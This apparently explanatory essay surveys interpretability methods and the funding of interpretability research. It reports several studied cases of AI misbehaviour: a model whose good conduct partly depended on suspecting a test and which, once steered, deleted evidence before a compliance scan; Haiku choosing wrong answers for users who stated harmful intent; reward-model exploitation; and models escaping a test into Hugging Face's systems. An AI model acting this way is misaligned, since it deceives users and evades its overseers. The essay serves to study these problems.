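In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes meant to detect harmful intent, using the nine-billion-weight version of the Gemma 2 model. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts hid a harmful request behind an unfamiliar jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's safety training. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals. The probes were nearly perfect even on both these kinds of prompt, so they had learned more than a list of risky words.

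A probe detects a correlation, and the model may not use the information the probe finds. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a prompt is in capitals, but that wouldn't show that the capitals contributed to a refusal.

Steering tests for a causal role by changing the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here v is a direction thought to represent a concept, and α sets how hard to push the activations along it. A negative α suppresses the concept. The direction can come from a probe or from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, as Son and colleagues did for refusals. If the reply changes as expected, the direction probably matters. But a hard enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so careful researchers also test random directions.

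### A model that suspected a test

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as a model deleting evidence against itself. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked in more than 80% of cases that the situation looked like a test. Its good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion, so Anthropic used steering to investigate.

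The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent the model's awareness of being tested. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. The other ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. The model misbehaved in 8–9% of scenarios when the most effective directions were suppressed, and in 1–5% or none for most of the others. Suppressing ten random features with the same force produced no misbehaviour and had less effect on how often the model mentioned tests.

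In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had been sharing trade techniques with students, and it had a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. It normally refused, but with one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, so suspicion of being tested may affect the model's behavior even when the model doesn't write about it.

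The figure of about 8% is the highest result from 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the push to make effects visible. It therefore doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when it thinks a situation is real. With only 100 scenarios, 8% is also statistically compatible with Sonnet 4's 11%.

The effect was smaller in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the number of misaligned actions from none to one or a few, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In a test about financial crime, the number stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that suspicion accounted for part of the improvement and that the model had also become better behaved. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the original tests as measuring awareness of evaluation instead of alignment. That reading is somewhat too strong for the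 data, because the steered model still did no worse than its predecessor.

The change has other possible explanations. A direction labelled as suspicion might also carry some of the model's ethical concerns, so that suppressing it removes both. Or the steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. The results with random directions are some evidence against general damage, but a random feature may be so unrelated to the task that suppressing it does no harm. The researchers also checked whether the four features that had grown most clearly during training predicted behaviour without steering. In 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model, these features distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance.

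The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model. Anthropic reported that it mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests and real use appear largely distinguishable in its internal representations. So far the company has seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering depend on someone guessing the right concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone having to guess. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The idea comes from the superposition hypothesis, which Cammarata now disputes as it applies to neurons.

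Given activations x, the autoencoder first computes a strength for every feature, z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), where f typically replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the two b terms are constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the rebuilt activations less accurate.

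In the two-neuron network, French, tennis and tax had the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a French text about tennis was stored as (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 rebuild that exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. Strengths of 2, 2 and 1 also rebuild it, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out, but the penalty is 5λ. Training on this objective therefore favours the first set, which is correct. But if the dictionary has room for a fourth feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87), that feature alone can rebuild the text for a penalty of λ. The autoencoder would then represent the text with one feature, "French tennis", where the network had stored two. The objective favours short descriptions, which may not match the parts the network uses.

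Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned activations of 2,304 numbers from the two-billion-weight Gemma 2 model into 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The label describes when the feature is active, but the feature may affect the output in a way the label doesn't suggest, or not at all.

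Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from a closely related kind of dictionary. When researchers asked a model the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active on the same word, and their labels would have been almost identical. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature was connected to later features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

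They then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promoted and the later features it was connected to. The groups were deliberately difficult, but the usual kind of label was almost no help in telling which feature mattered.

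### Tests against simpler methods

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent. They expected a probe that used only a few readable features to work better on new jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than an ordinary probe on new kinds of prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did significantly worse when run on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information about harmful intent.

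The features did help the researchers find mistakes in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from collections with different formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, and the probes had learned to rely on this difference. Correcting the mistake also helped the ordinary probes, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods exposed such flaws about as well.

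Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the team made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well even when most of the features it finds are wrong.

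The researchers next trained autoencoders on real language models while restricting how much part of each autoencoder could learn. Some had fixed, random feature directions, while others could move each direction only a limited distance from its random start. These restricted autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how readable their features were and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used the features to edit facts.

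This is a serious problem for anyone who treats readable features as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, but it is less damaging than it first appears. The language models were fully trained, so their activations had real structure that even a restricted autoencoder could pick up. The looser restriction also required a similarity of only at least 0.8 between a direction and its starting point, so the learned component could be up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. The "dead salmons" paper reports plausible explanations of untrained networks, which are a more direct warning.

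Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point to discoveries researchers made with them without knowing what to look for, such as the planted objective in the auditing contest. Google DeepMind considers them powerful for this kind of discovery, but thinks a researcher who already has a concept in mind will do better to collect examples of it. It notes that in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the autoencoder features did not beat the best direction, which came from subtracting a single pair of prompts.

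Another reply is that the method is still improving. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* accepts that a future version might be useful even if current ones are disappointing. Smith and colleagues named the Matryoshka autoencoder, which reduces some known faults, as one promising design. But it was among the three types that recovered only 7–9% of the features in the 2026 test with unequal frequencies. These results don't show that every feature is meaningless, but they are a good reason not to trust a feature without testing it by intervention.

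### Circuit tracing

Even a correct list of active features doesn't show how they produced the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tackled this by building a replacement model, a copy of the original in which readable features do the work of the neurons. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones. Training minimises

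Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

Here y is the output of the original neurons in a layer, and ŷ is the features' approximation of it. In the second term, a is a feature's strength, ‖W‖ is the size of what it writes to later layers, and c is a setting. The function tanh starts at zero and levels off at one, so the penalty for a strongly active feature stays close to λ however strong it gets. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

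The best replacement for a small, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers used only cases where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they add the missing part of each layer's output back in as an error term and copy the original's attention. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly, but this isn't evidence that the two work the same way, because the error terms guarantee the match.

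The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with arrows between features. The size of an arrow is the strength of the first feature times the weight connecting it to the second. If "Texas" has a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 1.5. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important ones. It typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers group them by hand.

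Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The researchers then tested the graph on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected a group of features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku identifies the state as a step towards its answer, because the result would not be expected if it had memorised the sentence about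 Dallas.

Anyone can now try this on some open models with *circuit-tracer*, a public program that draws the graphs and lets users change the features. But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of their prompts. The error terms can't be interpreted, and because the replacement model copies the original's attention, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

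### Why Haiku chose wrong answers

Attention also turned out to be important in explaining a drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) reports a study of 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly. When the researchers put a sentence before each question saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 out of 129). It picked the wrong option on the rest instead of refusing to answer.

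In most cases, the harmful sentence did not change which answer Haiku represented as true, so the model still had the right answer available. Haiku has a feature that is normally active on correct answers. With the harmful sentence in place, this feature was weaker overall but still stronger on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases.

Another possibility was that the model chose the right answer as usual and reversed it at a late stage. Certain components, called attention heads, normally find the correct option and carry its letter forward. If the model had reversed its answer late, these heads would still have attended mostly to the correct option. Instead they often attended more to the wrong one, so the error began earlier.

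A head decides where to look by giving each earlier token a score. The score multiplies two lists of numbers, a query q from the token where the head is gathering information and a key k from the token it might look at. Features contribute to both lists, so the score splits into a sum over pairs:

score = q · k = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ

where qᵢ is feature i's contribution to the query and kⱼ is feature j's contribution to the key. Anything the features miss adds further terms.

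In ordinary questions, a query feature for needing an answer combines with a key feature for correct answers to give the right option a high score. The harmful sentence activated another query feature, which the researchers called "refuse and redirect". In other text, this feature is active when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Combined with key features that detect harm, it lowered the score. This effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no direct effect on the features for correct answers.

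This could produce a wrong answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correct option normally scores 5 and the wrong one scores 1. If harm detection is active on the correct option and the refusal feature subtracts 4.5, the correct option drops to 0.5 and the wrong one wins. Suppressing the refusal feature should return the correct option's score to 5.

When the researchers suppressed it, accuracy rose to 93% (120 out of 129). Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is better evidence for this mechanism than a change throughout the model would be. They also strengthened harm detection on the wrong option. In the invented example, this would lower the wrong option's score to −3.5, so the model would choose the correct one. The real model's accuracy rose to 81%.

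In the third test, the researchers suppressed the harm-detection feature on the correct option. This should also have restored the option's score, but it did not consistently help. The researchers suggest that Haiku may assess harm in several layers and through several features, so enough of the signal remains when one is suppressed. They also found that parts of the activations missing from their dictionary interacted with the refusal feature in ways they didn't understand.

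The study identifies the stage at which the answer goes wrong and a feature that is responsible in most cases, and it finds that two rival accounts fail. The model answered correctly about half the time, which fits disrupted attention better than a deliberate plan, since a model that reliably found the right answer in order to avoid it would have scored close to zero.

The study did not trace the mechanism to any training examples. The base model, which Anthropic had not yet trained as an assistant, got every question right even with the harmful sentence, so later training must have either created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions. The study also did not show whether Anthropic wanted its model to mislead people who announce bad intentions or whether this was a side effect of training it to refuse. The researchers found signs of similar interactions when users described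 medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice. They presented the findings as early work, comparable to results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### The Jacobian lens

Tracing a circuit requires a large dictionary and a new graph for every prompt. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a less demanding way to see some of a model's intermediate steps. Its method, the Jacobian lens, translates the activations at each layer into words they make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

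A Jacobian is a grid of slopes. Here, it records how much a small change to each number in an early layer would change each number in the last layer. The researchers at Anthropic calculated it for many pairs of tokens in 1,000 passages of text and took the average:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t

where t is the token whose activations they change and t′ is the same token or a later one. To read some activations h, they calculate

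softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The function norm rescales the numbers. W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and treats the layer being read as if it were the last, which works poorly in early layers.

Averaging is meant to separate a direction's general effect on what the model is likely to say from its effect in one sentence. If a direction raises the score for "spider" by 1, 2 and 3 in three passages, its average effect is 2. If another raises the score by 6 in one passage and lowers it by 6 in the next, its average effect is zero and the lens leaves it out. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) supports this intuition with an analysis showing that the lens favours directions whose effects are consistent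 across contexts and token positions.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activations' component along the "spider" direction with one along the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

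Replacing "spider" took effect at earlier layers than replacing "8", which suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the answer. If the "spider" direction had just contained some of the answer "8", both replacements should have worked at the same layers. In a similar example, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively deeper layers.

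The lens describes only part of a model's activations, and that part never accounted for more than 10% of their variation. Some tasks also don't seem to use it. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that part, Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French and, when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, named a French one. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, so the information it needed for this must have been somewhere the swap did not reach.

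The lens's readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they fit together. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model answering a question about spiders or from one comparing them with something else. Because the lens has one direction per token, it can show "prompt injection" only as two separate words. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists the focus on single tokens and the limited range of layers among the lens's weaknesses.

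Researchers have already improved the averaging. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the strongest effects were concentrated in a small share of token pairs and proposed leaving out the others as noise. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into groups, calculates a Jacobian for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens. It still uses a single grid of numbers for each layer, so once built, it takes no more computation to apply.

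That is a considerable advantage over circuit tracing for a monitor that has to read many conversations. The lens has already shown words worth flagging, such as "fake" and "fictional", in models that were being tested. Its inventors don't claim that it would reveal every dangerous plan. A habit that training had made automatic might bypass the part of the model that the lens reads, as the continuation in Spanish did.

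### One cause among several

All these interventions can show that something inside a model affects its behaviour. It is much harder to show that nothing else does.

Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined. One example is a model trained, like the one in the auditing contest, to exploit a supposed bias toward chocolate in reward models that score recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables", so those features were a cause. But the graph showed that they contributed only weakly. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, contributed more, and training had apparently linked them directly to chocolate. A researcher who stopped after the suppression experiment would have reported the less important mechanism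 as the explanation.

A change that repairs a behaviour may also have little to do with what went wrong. In the study of harmful intent, making the wrong option look more harmful restored most of Haiku's accuracy, but the wrong option looking too harmless wasn't what had caused the errors. The intervention is still informative because the researchers had predicted its effect from an account of how the heads worked.

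A feature may have been involved even if suppressing it changes nothing, because other parts of a network can compensate when researchers disable one. Google DeepMind lists this self-repair among the obstacles to understanding networks. Suppressing parts in combination can help, but 20 features have more than a million possible combinations, and this method would still miss anything in the error terms.

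Researchers can rule out a rival explanation if it leads to a different prediction. One such rival was that Haiku reversed its answers late, which would require the attention heads to keep attending to the correct option. To rule out every rival, researchers would need a complete account of the computation, or at least a method known to miss very little.

This matters most when someone wants to show that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and a method detects a quarter of hidden aims and never raises false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. If it detected 95% of hidden aims, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues think their own method is very likely to miss the computation that matters for safety, so they would treat a search that found no problem as only very modest evidence that there was none.

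## What explanation costs and whether it is underfunded

Methods that miss much of what a model computes might improve if more people worked on them. That hope lies behind the funding claim, which amounts to this argument:

1. With more money, staff and computing power, researchers could explain large models much better.
2. They have less of these than they could use well.
3. So a lack of funding causes part of today's opacity.

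People who call explanation underfunded may mean that total spending on it is small, that it is small compared with what companies spend on making models more capable, or that extra spending would bring more benefit than it costs. The case for more funding depends on the third meaning, because a small field may already have all the money it can use, and a small share of an enormous budget can be a lot of money.

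### People and grants

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in the survey *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers apply simple tools such as probes and steering to specific safety problems. Another entry, *Monitoring concepts*, estimates that 50 to 100 work on finding the directions in a model's activations that represent concepts such as deception. If the two groups don't overlap, they total 80 to 160 people. At an assumed $500,000 a year each for salary, overheads and computing, they cost $40–80 million a year.

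These two entries leave out some work on models' internals and nearly all academic research on methods such as LIME and SHAP. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found 617 papers on explanation at three conferences in two years, so how small the field looks depends on whether these researchers are counted.

Public grants have been modest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, mostly before chatbots became popular. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets academics experiment on the internals of large open models using shared hardware. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research, though both covered much more than explanation.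 Private investors have put more money into a single company, Goodfire, which raised $50 million in 2025 and another $150 million early in 2026.

These sums are small for AI companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at $5 billion. That would pay for the 80 to 160 researchers for at least 60 years. So explanation outside the leading companies is underfunded in the first sense.

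### Anthropic's 6%

The clearest figure for the second sense comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20 went to safety research. The share was about 12% for the research that AI systems carried out themselves.

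Interpretability is only one kind of safety research, so its share was lower still. But Anthropic described 6% as a conservative estimate, because it left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing that runs safety classifiers. It also said that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model. A team of 50 people reading attribution graphs might use very little, so the share of computing is a poor measure of how much staff or attention the work receives.

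Anthropic chose to report computing partly because outsiders could check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". So far, the figure covers only one week at one company. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and acknowledges that comparisons between companies still lack a common method and independent checks.

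A rough conversion into dollars makes the 6% look less meagre. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's split between research and customers isn't public, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's was roughly even in 2025. If Anthropic's is similar, safety research used

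$10 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 = $300 million

of computing in the quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. Every tenth of this that went to interpretability would be worth $120 million a year, more than the estimated cost of all the researchers in the two survey entries. Anthropic's interpretability work could therefore be a tiny fraction of its budget and still be among the best-funded in the world.

Other companies have published little that is comparable. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. In August 2026 it introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That is a lot for one safety measure, but the system is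 meant to catch dangerous actions and doesn't have to explain them.

Regular disclosures would help show whether explanation is underfunded. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish a breakdown of how they use their computing, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. They would count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes cheating harder, but it would also hide some spending on explanation. If engineers traced a circuit to find out why a model failed at arithmetic and then fixed the fault, their work would count as capability research.

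### The price of an explanation

Explanation methods differ so much in cost that it is hard to tell from a budget figure alone what the money could buy. The table gives rough estimates, most based on assumed prices.

| Task | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Find which words in one prompt led to a refusal | Up to a few hundred dollars |
| Train Google's first set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 | $160,000 of computing, plus storage and staff |
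| Have a model label all 30 million features in that set | $33,000 to $340,000 |
| Trace the internal steps behind one reply | $450 per attempt |
| Retrain a model to test where a habit came from | Up to the cost of the original training |

The first estimate is $425, assuming 17,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each from a closed reasoning model at $25 per million tokens. The job costs much less if the researcher has the probabilities, unless they want exact Shapley values for a long prompt.

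The second is for Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report that it took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so a fifth is 6.3 × 10²². Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with the formula

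cost = operations / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where chip speed is the maximum number of operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. They use a speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴. With a utilisation of 25% and a price of $2.25 an hour, both within their ranges, the job takes about 70,600 chip-hours and costs $159,000. The ends of their ranges give $76,000 and $350,000. This is what it would cost to repeat the work on rented chips, since Google used its own, older ones. If the 20% covers only the finished autoencoders, failed experiments could multiply the total several times.

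Storage can cost more than computing. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million gigabytes. At an assumed cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost $450,000 a month. Google evidently pays much less, because the team calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them.

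At cloud prices, however, storing the activations would cost more than regenerating them. The activations from one location in the nine-billion-weight model take up about 100 tebibytes, which would cost $2,200 a month to store. Running the model over the same eight billion tokens takes about 2 × 9 billion × 8 billion operations, which would cost roughly $370 at the rates above. A university could therefore save money by regenerating the activations for each experiment, but it would lose the convenience that let Google's researchers retrain autoencoders at will.

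Neither cost is large for a company that trains leading models. A set of autoencoders a thousand times as expensive to train as Gemma Scope would cost $160 million, less than Anthropic recently spent on computing and infrastructure in two days. People who can do the work may be harder to find than the money. Gemma Scope had ten authors, who called it a significant engineering challenge. If it took the equivalent of five people working for six months, their time cost over $1 million at the rate assumed earlier, several times the cost of the computing.

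Labelling features is cheap because another model can do it. Suppose the model reads 2,000 tokens of example passages for each feature and writes a 50-token label. For 30 million features, it would read 60 billion tokens and write 1.5 billion. At $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, a small model would cost $33,000. A leading model at $5 and $25 would cost about $340,000. Testing the labels on new passages would cost extra.

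Tracing a reply is expensive because it takes human time. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits behind even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of work. At $150 an hour, a three-hour trace would cost $450. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic studied, so each success would cost about $1,800. If a chatbot wrote a billion replies a day, tracing one in every million would mean 1,000 traces a day. That is full-time work for 375 analysts, more than twice the 160 people at the top of the survey's range.

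AI agents might reduce this cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine agents worked a combined 800 hours on an open-ended safety problem, using about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At that rate of $22.50 an hour, three hours of tracing would cost under $70. But the agents could measure their progress with a score, which circuit tracing lacks, so cheap agents could produce many plausible explanations that nobody has time to check.

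Retraining is the one task on the list that can strain even a large budget. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. Their percentages imply that two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about $32 million and $27 million over one-year periods. Repeating one of these runs for each group of suspect documents would soon be unaffordable, and the small models that researchers use instead may pick up a habit in a different way than the full-size model does.

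### What more money would buy

The argument's first premise is convincing for tools that many people can share. Lieberum and colleagues built Gemma Scope because the cost of training a full set of autoencoders was limiting research outside industry. Google DeepMind followed it with a larger collection for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports over a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much data as the first. Researchers elsewhere now use it, for example in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), without paying to build their own.

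Cost still limits what these users can do. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that people tracing circuits consider dictionaries of about 16,000 features for each layer instead of 262,000. Larger dictionaries allow a richer analysis, but running them can become very expensive, especially on bigger models. The collection includes cross-layer transcoders only for the models with 270 million and one billion weights. Anthropic used this kind of dictionary to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A bigger budget would almost certainly let researchers trace more circuits.

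Yet the same announcement says the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders. Google can afford to train as many as it likes. Its researchers had lost confidence in the approach for reasons that more computing would not have changed, including its poor results compared with ordinary probes.

Funding is also of limited use when nobody can tell whether it has produced a good explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, and that neither algorithms nor experiments can fix a badly formulated problem. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues noted that researchers still had no agreed measure of a sparse autoencoder's quality.

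Labelling illustrates the danger. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that trained and random networks receive similar scores. A funder could therefore spend $340,000 on labels for a network that had learned nothing, with little in the scores to show it.

This is partly a reason to spend money differently. Funders could pay for more models with planted secrets, like the one in Anthropic's auditing contest. Researchers would know what was planted and could compare how well different methods find it. Such tests are unglamorous and help everyone, so they are a natural use of public or charitable money.

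Comments from funders give mixed support to the second premise, that researchers lack money they could use well. *New roles on my team*, an older post by an Open Philanthropy staff member, described the organization's giving for technical AI safety as far below the right long-term level. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker there, later wrote that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held back its spending. When his team looked for opportunities they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" to find few excellent projects ready to fund. These comments are about safety research in general and may be out of date, but they suggest that the field was at least as short of people as of money. Funding can train more researchers, but that takes years.

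### What companies gain from explanation

Companies may have a reason to spend less on explanation than would benefit everyone, because buyers can easily see whether a model writes working code but struggle to tell whether its developer understands it. Sales have grown quickly without such understanding. Anthropic's spending on computing grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion a quarter, which could hardly have happened if customers had insisted on explanations first.

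Another reason is that much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a project costs a company $100 million and prevents expected harm worth $300 million, of which the company itself would have suffered $30 million. The project would leave society $200 million better off and the company $70 million worse off, so a company that cared only about profit would not fund it. Publishing the results benefits society more but also helps competitors that paid nothing.

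Competition discourages spending on explanation, since a company that moves researchers and chips to it may fall behind one that doesn't. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders' view that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

But companies also have selfish reasons to explain their models. Engineers use explanations to find faults, and Bhatt and colleagues found in interviews that engineers were the main users of explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that people underestimate how hard it is to get a model adopted in practice, and that interpretability is a key factor in adoption. This argument is more plausible for a hospital's risk score than for a chatbot, but banks and hospitals buy language models too, and their regulators may ask for reasons. Developers also examine models before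 release, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI's new monitoring system supports both sides of this debate. The company agreed to a 20% overhead on the riskiest work and said it would not bill customers for it, so it will pay a lot for safety when the danger is obvious. But it agreed only after its models broke out of a test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

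Private incentives also favour some explanations over others. A developer gains from knowing enough to fix a fault, and may stop investigating once the fix works. It gains much less from giving a rejected applicant or an outside researcher an account they can check. Even if companies spend plenty on explanation, the public may therefore get too little of the kind it needs.

The value of extra spending is harder to estimate. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Taking computing from capability research as well lowers these chances by at most one more percentage point in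 the versions Gan tested.

Those benefits are large, but the model assumes that safety research as a whole produces knowledge that makes AI less dangerous. It estimates the value of extra computing under that assumption, and doesn't show whether a funder's next $10 million should go to interpretability.

### Whether interpretability already gets too much

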